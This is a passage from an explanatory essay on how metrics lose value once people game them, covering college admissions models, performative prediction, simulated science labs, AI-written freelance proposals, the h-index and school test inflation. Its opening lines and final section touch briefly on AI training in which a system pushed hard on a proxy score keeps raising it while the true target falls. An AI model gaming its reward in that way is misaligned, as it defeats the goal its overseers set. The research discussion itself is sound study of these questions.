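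Experiments on AI training have found the same rise and fall, but theory is of little help in predicting where the peak will be. Neth's results concern where optimisation ends, not how long the target improves before then. The peak can't be identified by watching the proxy either. For the school that started at (3, 3), x rose at every step in the table, both before and after the target began to fall.

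## How does a gamed metric fail as feedback?

People use metrics to learn as well as to choose. A college uses scores to learn which applicants know more, which ways of preparing applicants work, and how much weight to give next year's scores. Gaming can make scores misleading for any one of these purposes while leaving them useful for the others.

### Ranking

Pick two applicants at random. If knowledge and score are jointly normal, the chance that the one who knows more also scores higher is

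1/2 + arcsin(R) ÷ π

where arcsin is the inverse sine, in radians. To derive this, let X be the difference between the two applicants in knowledge, in standard units. The difference in their scores is then R × X + √(1 − R²) × Y, where Y is independent of X. Now plot X and Y as a point on a plane. Because both are normal with the same spread, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The directions in which X and the score difference are both positive form a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(R). An equal wedge on the opposite side covers the cases where both are negative. Dividing the two wedges by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula.

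| R | Random pair in the right order | Pair whose knowledge differs by two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 85% | 99.8% |
| 0.60 | 70% | 86% |
| 0.30 | 60% | 67% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.40 | 37% | 27% |

The first three values of R come from the earlier example of accelerating gaming, at pressures of 0, 4 and 8. A coin toss would order half the pairs correctly, so at a pressure of 8 the test has lost most of its advantage over a coin toss. Even when one applicant is far better than the other, the test gets the order wrong a third of the time.

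The scores alone don't reveal this. As pressure rises from 0 to 8 in that example, the spread of knowledge becomes five times as large, but the spread of scores becomes fifteen times as large. A college without a separate measure of knowledge could easily take the wider gaps between applicants' scores as a sign that the test now separates people better.

### Credit

Suppose the college also wants to know whether higher stakes are making applicants learn. Under the earlier effort curves, a pressure of λ adds √λ points of knowledge and λ points of gaming. A small further increase in λ adds knowledge at a rate of 1/(2√λ) and gaming at a rate of 1, so the real share of the next gain in score is

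1 ÷ (1 + 2√λ)

| Pressure (λ) | Real share of the whole gain so far | Real share of the next gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 33% | 20% |
| 16 | 20% | 11% |
| 100 | 9% | 5% |

The next gain is always worth less than the average past gain. If a college carefully audited its results at λ = 16 and found that a fifth of the improvement was real, it would still overestimate the benefit of going further by almost a factor of two.

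More data averages out luck, but it doesn't remove the effect of gaming. Suppose a school randomly assigns 20,000 pupils to two courses. An algebra course raises scores by 6 points, all of which reflect greater knowledge. A course on test technique raises them by 9 points, of which only 1 does. The trial will correctly and precisely show that the test-technique course raises scores more. If the school adopts that course because of this result, each pupil gains 5 points less knowledge than they would have from the algebra course.

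Searching through many methods makes things worse. If the methods' gaming effects vary three times as much as their real effects, and the two are unrelated, then only a tenth of a method's apparent advantage is real, by the same arithmetic as for noise. Measured in standard deviations of the real effects, the top-scoring of 100 methods would look 7.9 units better than average but would really be about 0.8 units better. The school would still be copying a better method than average, but it would mostly be copying habits that raise scores through gaming.

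John and colleagues describe addiction as a failure of this kind in the brain. Bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger, accompany unexpected rewards and help the brain work out which action led to the reward. Many addictive drugs act directly on the dopamine system, so the brain overvalues drug-taking and the things associated with it.

### Refitting the weight

A college that notices the problem may decide to re-estimate how much a score is worth. Suppose it bases scholarships on an estimate of each applicant's knowledge:

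estimated knowledge = β × score + a constant

At first, nothing depends on the test, so nobody games it. With no noise, the scores equal knowledge, so the college finds that the right weight is 1. Frankel and Kartik call a decision-maker naive if she adopts this weight without expecting anyone to respond.

Applicants do respond. At a weight of β, gaming is kβ times as spread out as knowledge, where k is the manipulability defined earlier. Suppose that gaming ability is unrelated to knowledge (r = 0) and that the college eventually finds out how much each applicant knew. It then fits a new line from scores to knowledge. With gaming in the place of noise, the earlier formula for the slope gives

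new β = 1 ÷ (1 + k² × β²)

When k is 1, the college cuts the weight from 1 to 0.5 after finding that applicants heavily gamed the test. At a weight of 0.5 applicants game less, so the next year's scores look better and the college raises the weight to 0.8. The weight then drops to 0.61, rises to 0.73, and eventually settles at 0.68. This is a fixed point because the weight the college uses is also the best weight for the data it gets.

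Not every college gets there. Suppose the weight keeps switching between two values, a and b. Each has to produce the other:

a × (1 + k²b²) = 1 and b × (1 + k²a²) = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives ab = 1/k², and substituting this back gives a + b = 1. Two different numbers that add up to 1 have a product below 1/4, so a cycle requires k > 2. Because a higher weight leads to a lower estimate, the rule either settles or ends up in such a cycle, so it settles when k is at most 2. When k is above 2, it settles only if it starts exactly at the fixed point.

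For k = 3, the two values are about 0.87 and 0.13. In a year when the weight is 0.13, hardly anyone games the test, R is 0.93, and the college concludes that the test is excellent. So it raises the weight to 0.87. Everyone games the test, R falls to 0.36, and the college concludes that the test is poor. Each conclusion accurately describes that year's data but is a bad guide to the next year.

The swings depend on the assumption that applicants adjust fully every round. If applicants moved only halfway to their new level of gaming each year, or the college moved only halfway to each new estimate, the weight for k = 3 would settle at about 0.40 within a few rounds. Real applicants probably take more than a year to discover how a changed rule works, so a persistent two-year cycle may be rare. But when applicants adjust slowly, the first year's data after a change will make the test look more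 robust than it is.

### What does the wrong weight cost?

Frankel and Kartik measure the loss as the average squared gap between the college's estimate and the applicant's true knowledge. They split it into two parts:

- Information loss is the error that would remain even if the college drew the best possible line through the current data.
- Misallocation loss is the extra error from using a different line.

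Take the variance of knowledge as the unit, and assume that the college corrects for the average amount of gaming. The estimate misses a share 1 − β of the variation in knowledge, and it adds β times the gaming, whose spread is kβ. The total loss is therefore

(1 − β)² + k²β⁴

and the information loss is 1 − R², or k²β² ÷ (1 + k²β²). For k = 1 the split is as follows.

| Weight (β) | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total |
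|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the scores) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (naive) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the scores are perfect but the college ignores them. In the last row, it uses them as if they were still perfect, and does no better than if it had given every applicant the same average rating. In general, the naive loss is k², so keeping the old weight is better than ignoring the test when k is below 1 and worse when k is above 1. At k = 2, the naive college's loss is four times that of a college that ignores the scores. The college whose weight swings between 0.87 and 0.13 has an average loss of 3, even though it re-estimates the weight every year.

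The fixed point always beats ignoring the scores, as Frankel and Kartik point out, but it can mislead a careful analyst. Her model fits the current data as well as any line can, and refitting it changes nothing. She has no reason to suspect that her use of the test causes the remaining loss of 0.32, or that a college would do better if it could commit to a somewhat lower weight.

Competition can push a market to the same fixed point even if nobody refits anything on purpose. In Frankel and Kartik's second interpretation of the fixed point, there are many banks or colleges, each too small to affect how people game. A bank that gave credit data less weight than the current data justify would put itself at a disadvantage without making borrowers game any less.

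### When does retraining converge?

Machine-learning engineers run into the same loop when they retrain a model on data that the previous version has influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of this loop, in which a prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome or the data. Gaming is one example. Another is a bank that expects a borrower to default and so may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

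They call a model stable if it has the lowest possible error on the data it brings about, so retraining returns the same model. They call a model optimal if it has the lowest error when each candidate is judged on the data it would bring about. A weight of 0.68 is stable for the college with k = 1, but it isn't optimal.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point:

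sensitivity × smoothness ÷ curvature < 1

Sensitivity limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. Smoothness limits how fast the slope of the error function can change as the parameters or the data change. Curvature is the least amount by which the error function bends upwards (strong convexity). If two models differ, the data they produce differ by at most sensitivity times the gap between the models. Retraining on those data gives two new models that differ by at most smoothness ÷ curvature times the difference in the data. If sensitivity × smoothness ÷ curvature is below 1, every round of retraining therefore brings the two models closer together, and they converge to the same point.

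Perdomo and colleagues show that the condition can't be relaxed in general, because whenever the product is 1 or more there are problems on which retraining never settles. The same is true if the curvature requirement is dropped. But these are worst cases. For the college's rule, an argument that requires every round to bring any two weights closer guarantees convergence only for k below about 1.54, though the rule converges up to k = 2. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can converge without strong convexity if the data respond to the model in a somewhat different way, which extends the theory to models whose error functions have no simple bowl shape.

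The 2020 paper also simulates a lender, using 18,357 people's records from a public credit data set. Applicants can change three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, and shift each in proportion to its weight in the lender's model. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants' sensitivity was low and failed to converge when it was high. A more cautious procedure, which took one small step towards a better model each round, also converged at low sensitivities, although none of the values tested met the theoretical condition for that procedure. Every simulated applicant shifts by the same amount, so the experiment tests stability but leaves out the unequal gaming that lowers R.

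Cut-offs can also keep retraining from settling, because a small change in the prediction can make the outcome jump. In Perdomo and colleagues' simplest example, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable prediction exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common in practice, because institutions often act on whether a prediction passes a threshold. If a college has a pass mark, for example, a tiny change in the mark can switch a whole group of applicants between preparing hard and giving up.

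Even when retraining converges, the result can be bad. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when sensitivity is low relative to curvature. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example of what can happen otherwise, in which retraining converges whenever sensitivity is below a certain limit. But if sensitivity is above half that limit and still below it, retraining converges to the model with the highest error of all those available, once the data's response is taken into account.

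### Selection without intent

In all these cases somebody responds to an incentive. Credit can also favour bad methods when everyone is honest and nobody responds to the incentive, as long as the methods of successful people are the ones that survive. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, show this with 100 simulated laboratories. The metric is the number of papers a lab publishes, and the target is reliable knowledge.

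Each lab tests hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. It has a level of effort between 1 and 100, which stands for how rigorous its methods are. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. With a power of W (the chance of detecting a true effect) and an effort of e,

chance of starting a study in each step = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e)

false-positive rate = W ÷ (1 + (1 − W) × e)

Journals publish every new positive result and no new negative ones. After each step, the program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest of them. It then draws another ten, and the most successful of these founds a new lab with nearly the same methods. Labs never cheat or change their own methods.

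The labs began with an effort of 75 and a power of 0.8. When effort could mutate and power stayed fixed, average effort fell and the share of false findings rose over a million steps, averaged across 50 runs. The formulas show how strong the selection is. The table leaves out replications.

| | Effort 75 | Effort 15 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% | 67% |
| Papers per 100 steps | 7.8 | 19.9 | 68 |
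| True findings among them | 5.0 | 6.1 | 8.0 |
| False findings among them | 2.8 | 13.8 | 60 |
| Share of papers that are false | 36% | 69% | 88% |

In this model, a lab with the lowest effort publishes almost nine times as much as a careful one. It also makes more true discoveries, because careless work is faster and no worse at detecting real effects. But readers are worse off, because they can trust about two in three papers at the start and only one in eight at the end. If careless methods also missed more real effects, as they often would, the number of true discoveries might fall too.

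By then the labs use nearly the same methods, so differences in how much they game the metric barely distort their ranking. The feedback fails because it assigns credit wrongly. The system has repeatedly rewarded whatever produced papers, without any check on what the papers were worth.

### Does replication stop the decline?

Smaldino and McElreath then let labs repeat published studies. Effort still collapsed, even under generous conditions. Journals accepted all replications, each worth half as much as a new finding, and a lab whose result failed to replicate lost the value of 100 papers.

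A coding error affected one of these experiments. Labs were supposed to pass on their own tendency to replicate, but the program always used the initial rate of 1 per cent. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) report finding the error after Kohrt independently rebuilt the model from its written description. In the corrected version, replications surged to nearly 100 per cent of all studies after about 730,000 steps, then declined again.

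The rewards explain the surge. A replication was worth half a paper for certain, whereas a new study by a careful lab gave a publishable result only one time in eight. But labs gained more by doing replications carelessly, so effort kept falling. Once more than half of new studies gave positive results, new studies again brought more reward than replications. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction, but the main conclusion stands.

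The error didn't affect the experiments with a fixed rate of replication. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort declined to its minimum, though more slowly. With enough replication, careful labs (effort 75) did better on average than careless ones (effort 15), because they were less likely to suffer the huge penalty. Effort still fell because the model picks its founders from the labs with the best records, and those were careless labs that nobody had caught.

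This suggests the result might depend on such harsh selection. In a related model, *Open science and modified funding lotteries* used a milder rule under which any lab could found a new one, with probability proportional to its number of papers. The decline was only slightly less dramatic.

The evidence from real science is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was only 0.24 and showed no trend, despite decades of well-known papers urging researchers to use larger samples. This lack of improvement fits the idea that career incentives work against rigour, but it could also occur because large samples are expensive. The reviews also don't show the steady decline that the simulation produces.

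### What if people care about the goal?

The simulated labs cannot detect that their work is poor, or care that it is. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, argues that this omits a force that might limit the decline. In his model, methods are still inherited, but each of 100 agents also chooses how much effort to make and, in some versions, wants to serve the shared goal.

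The model represents each agent's practice as an angle lying between two directions, one for the proxy and one for the goal. In the main version, the two directions are 45 degrees apart. A unit of effort in the proxy's direction adds 1 to the proxy and 0.71 to the goal, while a unit in the goal's direction adds 0.71 to the proxy and 1 to the goal. Agents compare their proxy performance with a survival threshold. Those below it feel the loss strongly and may drop out, while the practices of those above it spread.

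When agents had no concern for the goal, competition had mixed effects. Under weak competition, agents made little effort. As competition grew, they worked harder, and less talented agents were more likely to drop out, but so were those whose practices served the goal. Under very strong competition, many stopped trying. After 100 rounds, performance on the goal was highest when about 60 per cent of agents fell below the threshold.

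When agents also cared about the goal, their practices still drifted towards the proxy over 10,000 rounds but stopped short of it. Agents who drifted too far got so little satisfaction from their work that they didn't put in enough effort to survive, even though their methods raised the proxy most efficiently. Where the drift stopped depended on the quality of the proxy and how strongly the agents cared about the goal, while competition mainly affected its speed. When agents could also choose their own practices, those practices ended up about twice as far from the proxy's direction.

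Braganza calls the resting point "lock-in" because agents knowingly go on contributing less to the goal than they would like. His result usefully corrects the idea that selection must always run to the extreme. How reassuring it is depends on how strongly real scientists or teachers care about the goal relative to the pressure on them, and the model assumes that strength instead of measuring it.

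One of his results is that people who care more about the goal can score lower on the proxy if it is so poor that pursuing it fully would harm the goal. A manager who sees only the proxy would then be misled into thinking that commitment to the goal is a problem.

### Is there a general law?

John and colleagues think the same process is at work in labs, markets, brains and animals. In their account, pressure for a proxy to diverge from its goal arises whenever two conditions hold. Feedback based on the proxy must have consequences for the agents, and the system must be complex enough that agents can raise the proxy in ways partly independent of the goal.

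Some marsupial mothers, for example, bear more young than they have teats, so the newborns have to race for a place. One observer counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. The race selects for speed as a proxy for health, and marsupials are born with exceptionally strong forearms. An infant that puts its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier rival that has developed more evenly.

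John and colleagues argue that such failures can last, although they accept that selection on the user of a proxy limits divergence. Many biologists would doubt this, because a mother or a mate that relied on a misleading signal would leave fewer descendants, so signals that persist are probably honest. Economists have often made a similar argument, taking the survival of a company's pay scheme as evidence that it works. John and colleagues reply that these arguments assume an equilibrium which real systems may not have reached, and that some public institutions face little selection at all. An exam board, for example, may keep using a useless exam for decades, whereas a company with useless targets may go bankrupt.

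A more radical objection is that there is no separate goal for the proxy to diverge from. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that an addict's behaviour reflects the addict's preferences. If that is true by definition, dopamine can't be a failed proxy for what the addict wants. John and colleagues object that this rules out failure by assumption, though they also have to make an assumption, that there is a goal which behaviour doesn't reveal.

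The account is also hard to refute. It predicts a pressure towards divergence but allows for any number of forces that might cancel it, so a proxy that keeps tracking its goal doesn't count as evidence against it. John and colleagues describe the link between complexity and divergence as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing. The Brazilian exam, which became a better predictor when its stakes rose, suggests that their two conditions aren't enough to predict even whether a proxy will get better or worse.

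## What has happened to metrics that people learned to game?

A metric's scores alone can't show that it has stopped tracking its target, so researchers need a second measure of the target. The table lists the second measures they have used in five settings.

| Setting | Metric | Target | Second measure of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance work | How closely a proposal fits the job | Ability to do the job | Whether the hired worker finishes with a five-star rating |
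| Job and start-up pitches | How good the pitch looks | Expertise in the field | The writer's known work history |
| Research papers | Complexity of the prose | Quality of the research | Peer review |
| Scientists' careers | The h-index, a citation count | Standing among scientists | Awards |
| Schools | A test with consequences | What pupils know | Another test, without consequences |

### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

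Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied small coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire freelancers for short tasks. Their data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to grade the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how well they fitted the job post. A proposal that was nearly a copy of another by the same worker got no marks for tailoring.

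Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting their bid by $26, when the average bid was $149. Employers had good reason to prefer better proposals, because among the workers they hired, each extra point in the proposal's score went with a 1.7 percentage point rise in the chance of finishing the job with five stars, or about 5 percentage points per standard deviation.

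Tailored proposals were useful to employers only as a signal. Writing one took effort, and workers who put more effort into the proposal were also more likely to do the job well. The effort was small, as the median worker took 42 seconds to read the post and apply, but it was enough to distinguish between workers, much as in Spence's signalling model.

Afterwards, the link with job completion disappeared. By 2024, each extra point was associated with a change of −0.01 percentage points in the chance of a five-star finish, with a standard error of 0.26. Employers also gave proposals less attention but didn't ignore them. A standard deviation was now worth $15.

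Range restriction doesn't easily explain the drop. Completion is known only for hired workers, which could hide part of the link, but this effect should have been stronger before ChatGPT, when employers chose workers largely by their proposals.

### Did gaming spread further, or did its meaning change?

The standard deviation of the scores rose from 3.0 to 4.6, contrary to the common idea that AI makes all applications look the same. This fits the natural guess that AI added a lot of variation unrelated to ability, so that the gaming spread (h) outgrew everything else.

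Extra variation unrelated to ability can't easily be the whole explanation, though. It would leave the covariance between scores and completion unchanged, so the slope of the line from scores to completion would fall only because the variance of scores had risen, by a factor of (4.63 ÷ 2.96)², or 2.4. The slope would drop from 1.7 percentage points to 0.7, but the actual estimate is nearly three standard errors below that. This test is rough, because the spreads describe all applicants and the slopes describe only those hired. The evidence is also weaker when Galdin and Silbert control for reputation, price, country and time of arrival. The slope after ChatGPT is then 0.25 rather than the predicted 0.65, and the difference could be chance.

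The time workers spent on their proposals is better evidence. Before ChatGPT, the same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when she spent longer on it. In April 2023 the platform introduced its own AI writing tool, and proposals written with it tended to score lower for tailoring the longer workers spent on them. These proposals averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Time spent still predicted almost as well as before whether a worker would finish the job with a five-star rating, but employers could no longer tell from the proposals which workers were diligent.

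In the model's terms, tailoring was always gaming, because workers added it to win the job. It worked as a metric because better workers could tailor more easily, which kept r high. When a score is mostly gaming, R is close to r, and AI removed the difference in effort that had kept r high. R can collapse this way even if h never grows, so a college that watched only for a widening gap in test preparation would miss the collapse.

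### What would a market without proposals look like?

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market to estimate the harm from losing the signal. The model assumes that more able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. When fitted to data from before ChatGPT, it gives a correlation of 0.55 between proposal scores and ability. The model infers each worker's ability from the worker's price and effort, so this correlation isn't a direct measurement of R.

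In a simulated market where proposals carried no information, employers had to rely on prices and on visible facts such as reputation and country. They hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. The visible facts were a poor substitute for proposals because they accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. More able workers also tended to need higher pay to make a job worthwhile, so they lost out when employers gave more weight to price.

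The average winning bid fell by 5 per cent and workers' total gains from the market by 4 per cent. Although the ranking was badly damaged, employers ended up about as well off as before, because they paid less for the less able workers they got. That result depends on the fierce competition between workers on this platform, and may not hold for a college, which can't offer its weaker students a lower price.

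The simulation also describes an extreme that the real market hadn't reached by 2024, when employers still put some value on a good proposal.

### How employers responded

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch of the same AI tool with data on 5.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs in 2023. They measured tailoring more simply, by the overlap in keywords between the proposal and the job post. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, which allowed a comparison with workers who couldn't.

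Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations. It also seems to have made employers about 50 per cent more likely to contact the worker, although that estimate is imprecise and the benefit of having access faded after two months. Tailoring became a weaker predictor of employers' choices. Its link with being contacted fell by 51 per cent and with getting an offer by 79 per cent, even though workers wrote only about 17 per cent of proposals with the tool.

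These figures compare proposals with what employers did, not with how good the workers were, so they are better evidence about the weight (β) that employers put on the metric than about R. Employers who had noticed a fall in R would be expected to lower β, and in a November 2026 version of the paper, Cui and colleagues report that the drop was larger among experienced employers. Employers shifted towards work histories instead. The link between a worker's review ranking and being contacted rose by 5 per cent, but there was no such rise for job offers. This shift favours established freelancers over newcomers with no reviews.

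The shares of jobs filled and completed didn't visibly change. Cui and colleagues suggest that reviews partly made up for the loss of information in proposals, but they call the result preliminary. Those shares can also stay the same while jobs go to less suitable people.

Their theoretical model assumes that AI adds the same amount to every proposal it helps with. AI is then like a trick that only some applicants know, and R would recover once everyone used the tool. Their data suggest a less hopeful outcome. The workers who had written the least tailored proposals gained the most from access, while the best writers gained 27 per cent less than the worst. If everyone used the tool, the differences between good and bad writers would therefore be smaller than before, and the same amount of luck would hide more of them.

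In two field experiments on cover letters in *Labor market signals* (2026), weaker applicants' letters also improved the most, but the better letters did not bring them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by people more highly.

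### When could AI make a pitch more informative?

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argue that AI can help or hurt the people who read applications. In their model, the quality of a pitch is

effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise

In equilibrium everyone makes the same effort, so effort cancels out of the comparison, as equal gaming does. The comparison then depends on whether AI gives experts or non-experts the larger boost, so the key quantity is again r, with that boost in place of gaming.

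Take the numbers that they use for illustration, with a variance of 1 for expertise, 1 for noise and 2 for the boost. Without AI, R squared is 1/2. If the covariance between expertise and boost is c, then with AI

R² = (1 + c)² ÷ (4 + 2c)

This exceeds 1/2 when c is above 0.62, which corresponds to an r of 0.44. AI therefore makes pitches more informative only if experts get a sufficiently larger boost than others, so that their lead grows relative to the noise.

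Cowgill and colleagues add that AI would also help if it favoured non-experts strongly enough, since readers could then treat a brilliant pitch as a sign of ignorance. They think this is less likely in practice, and the algebra gives a reason to agree. It can happen only if the boosts are more than twice as spread out as expertise, and with the variances above, no value of r would produce it.

### An experiment with known experts

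The experiments in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* have an advantage over data from a real market because the researchers knew who the experts were. In 2023 they recruited 343 people. The job candidates had experience in data science or management consulting, and the entrepreneurs in retail or education. Each person wrote a pitch for their own field and one for the other field in the pair, first without ChatGPT and then with the option of using it to improve the text. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing each read at least eight pitches, knowing which ones involved ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that each writer was an expert.

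Cowgill and colleagues summarise the result as a 4 to 9 per cent increase in screening errors. The 4 per cent figure comes from a measure of how unsure the evaluators were, and the 9 per cent figure from the logarithm of the squared gap between their estimates and the truth. The average squared gap itself rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The measures disagree because evaluators became more cautious. With ChatGPT, the share of confidently right judgements fell from 22 to 19 per cent, and the share of confidently wrong ones fell from 17 to 16 per cent. A logarithm gives a lot of weight to the loss of nearly perfect judgements and little to the drop in very bad ones.

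The evaluators also had little accuracy to lose. Half the pitches came from experts, so an evaluator who always answered "50 per cent" would have had an average squared error of 0.25, which is better than the real evaluators managed with or without ChatGPT. They could distinguish experts slightly, putting the chance of expertise above 60 per cent for 36 per cent of the pitches by experts and 32 per cent of the others. But a short pitch from a stranger was already a weak metric, so the experiment can't show how much AI would damage a strong one.

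Other results fit the idea that ChatGPT narrowed the gap between experts and non-experts. Evaluators rated the pitches slightly higher on average, and the variance of their ratings fell by about 9 per cent. They were also willing to pay about $39 rather than $37 for other evidence, such as a background check. Over the whole sample, the covariance between expertise and the boost from ChatGPT was slightly negative, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.07).

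The covariance was clearly negative for writers from English-speaking countries and clearly positive for the rest. One possible reason is that people with limited English who know an industry also know its English vocabulary, so they can steer ChatGPT and catch its mistakes. As the model predicts, the logarithmic measure of error rose for the first group and fell for the second. The measure of evaluators' uncertainty differed in the same direction, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is some evidence that the same tool can make a metric worse in one population and better in another, but it relies mainly on the measure that is hardest to interpret.

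The average effects in this experiment and the Freelancer.com data go in the same direction but differ greatly in size. One reason may be that employers on the platform couldn't tell which proposals involved AI, whereas the evaluators in the experiment could and adjusted their judgements. Freelancers competing with dozens of others also had a much stronger reason to make full use of the tool than volunteers who earned about $12 an hour however well they did.

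### Complex prose in research papers

Readers have often taken precise, sophisticated prose as a sign of careful research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable that sign still is. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from three large archives, covering January 2018 to June 2024. To find papers written with AI, they compared the words in each abstract with those in older abstracts and in a language model's rewrites of the older ones. Their metric for sophisticated prose was a standard readability formula, reversed so that longer sentences and words scored higher.

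More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers from 2023 onwards without signs of AI, but with a lower chance for papers with signs of AI. The pattern held in all three archives. It also appeared in the review scores of 7,243 submissions, including rejected papers, to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

A reversal is more than a loss of information, and in the model it requires a negative r. Perhaps researchers with weaker results rely more on AI to make them look better. Or careful authors may rework the AI's text while careless ones paste it in unchanged, in which case the most elaborate prose among AI-assisted papers would come from the least careful authors. Kusumegi and colleagues say that their method almost certainly misses authors who edit heavily, so careless authors are probably overrepresented among the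 papers it flags.

Peer review is also less independent of the metric than job completion is, because referees read the prose they are judging. If they used to be impressed by complex writing and now dislike text that sounds like a chatbot, the correlation would change sign even if the research were just as good. Kusumegi and colleagues say their findings aren't causal.

The reversal also applies only within the AI-assisted group. Complexity is a bad sign in those papers and a good sign in the rest. An editor who can't tell which papers are AI-assisted has only the overall correlation, which depends on how many papers of each kind arrive and how much the two groups differ in average complexity and quality. The mixture is changing quickly. Researchers who adopted AI went on to post 36 to 60 per cent more papers than similar researchers who hadn't, depending on the archive.

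### The h-index and scientific awards

A metric can decay without AI, and perhaps without gaming. A scientist has an h-index of 30 if 30 of her papers have at least 30 citations each. The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the index in 2005, and universities and funders now use it in decisions about jobs and grants.

*The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) compares the h-index with awards such as Nobel Prizes and membership of national academies. The sample was 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics. The paper measures agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

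In physics, τ stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010 and then fell to 0.00 by 2019. The average over all four fields and two citation databases fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. The index also became worse at predicting awards five years ahead, with τ falling from 0.32 for predictions made in 2004 to 0.24 for those made in 2014.

The correlation in physics broke down within 15 years of the h-index's invention, which seems to fit Goodhart's law well, but Koltun and Hafner attribute the decline to changes in authorship. The highly cited physicists in their sample had an average of 78 co-authors per paper in 1994, 121 in 2004 and 952 in 2019. Large experiments list every member of the collaboration on every paper, and each paper counts fully towards every member's h-index. This adds a lot of variation that has little to do with the individual.

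In the equation, that variation could count as noise or as gaming, depending on why people joined. A particle physicist who needs an accelerator has little choice but to work with thousands of others, and such collaborations were growing before the h-index existed. But an index that gives every co-author full credit rewards people for getting their names on more papers. The decline also remained after Koltun and Hafner removed everyone with an average of more than 100 co-authors, so giant experiments can't be the only cause. We can't tell from their data how much of the wider growth in co-authorship was a response to the metric.

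A modified index supports their explanation. It divides each paper's citations by the number of authors before computing h, and its average τ was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019. If the h-index had failed because citations in general had become meaningless, this version should have failed too. But hardly anyone's career depended on the modified index during that period. If hiring committees used it, researchers would have a reason to leave junior colleagues off their papers.

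Range restriction may exaggerate the decline. Koltun and Hafner selected researchers who had many citations at the end of the period, which narrows the range of h-index values most in the final years. This selection would affect the modified index less, because that index is less closely tied to total citations. They found the same pattern in the less cited half of their sample, but those researchers had also been selected for their high citation counts.

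### School tests with and without consequences

All these cases concerned whether the metric still ranked people correctly. Researchers studying school tests have mostly asked whether average scores have risen more than average knowledge. They usually compare a test that has consequences for schools or pupils with an audit test that has none.

The American education researcher Daniel Koretz did much of the early work. *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), by Koretz, Linn and colleagues, studied a large school district that pressed its schools to raise test scores, and found that pupils did better on whichever test their teachers were preparing them for. When the district switched to a similar test from another publisher, the average third-grade mathematics score dropped by about half a school year, then recovered within four years. The researchers then gave the old test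 to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than pupils had when that test counted.

Koretz and Barron (1998) found a similar gap in Kentucky, where schools could earn rewards or face sanctions for their results on a state test. In mathematics, gains on the state test were about four times as large as those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey that had no consequences for the schools. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state test but didn't rise on the federal one. Two tests never cover exactly the same material, so some of the difference may be learning that the federal test didn't measure, but this is unlikely to explain most of it.

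In 1996, Chicago began to hold back pupils with low scores and put failing schools on probation. Brian Jacob's *Accountability, incentives and behavior* (2005) reports that scores on the city's test then rose sharply compared with earlier trends and with other Midwestern cities. Younger pupils, however, did no better than before on a low-stakes state exam. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggests that the gains came from skills specific to the test and from pupils trying harder. Schools also placed more pupils in special education and spent less time on science and social studies. Cutting time on those two subjects, which the city's test left out, could have lowered the real target.

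All three studies show that H rose on average. These averages don't show what happened to R, which depends on how unevenly the schools gamed. Measuring the change in R requires both scores for the same schools or pupils. The Brazilian study had such data, using later graduation as the second measure, and in that study the ranking improved.

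## What do experiments on AI training show?

Researchers who train AI systems can choose how hard to push a system towards a higher score, and they can measure a stand-in for the target throughout. This is close to raising the stakes of a school test in small steps and giving every pupil an audit test at each step, which a school district can't do.

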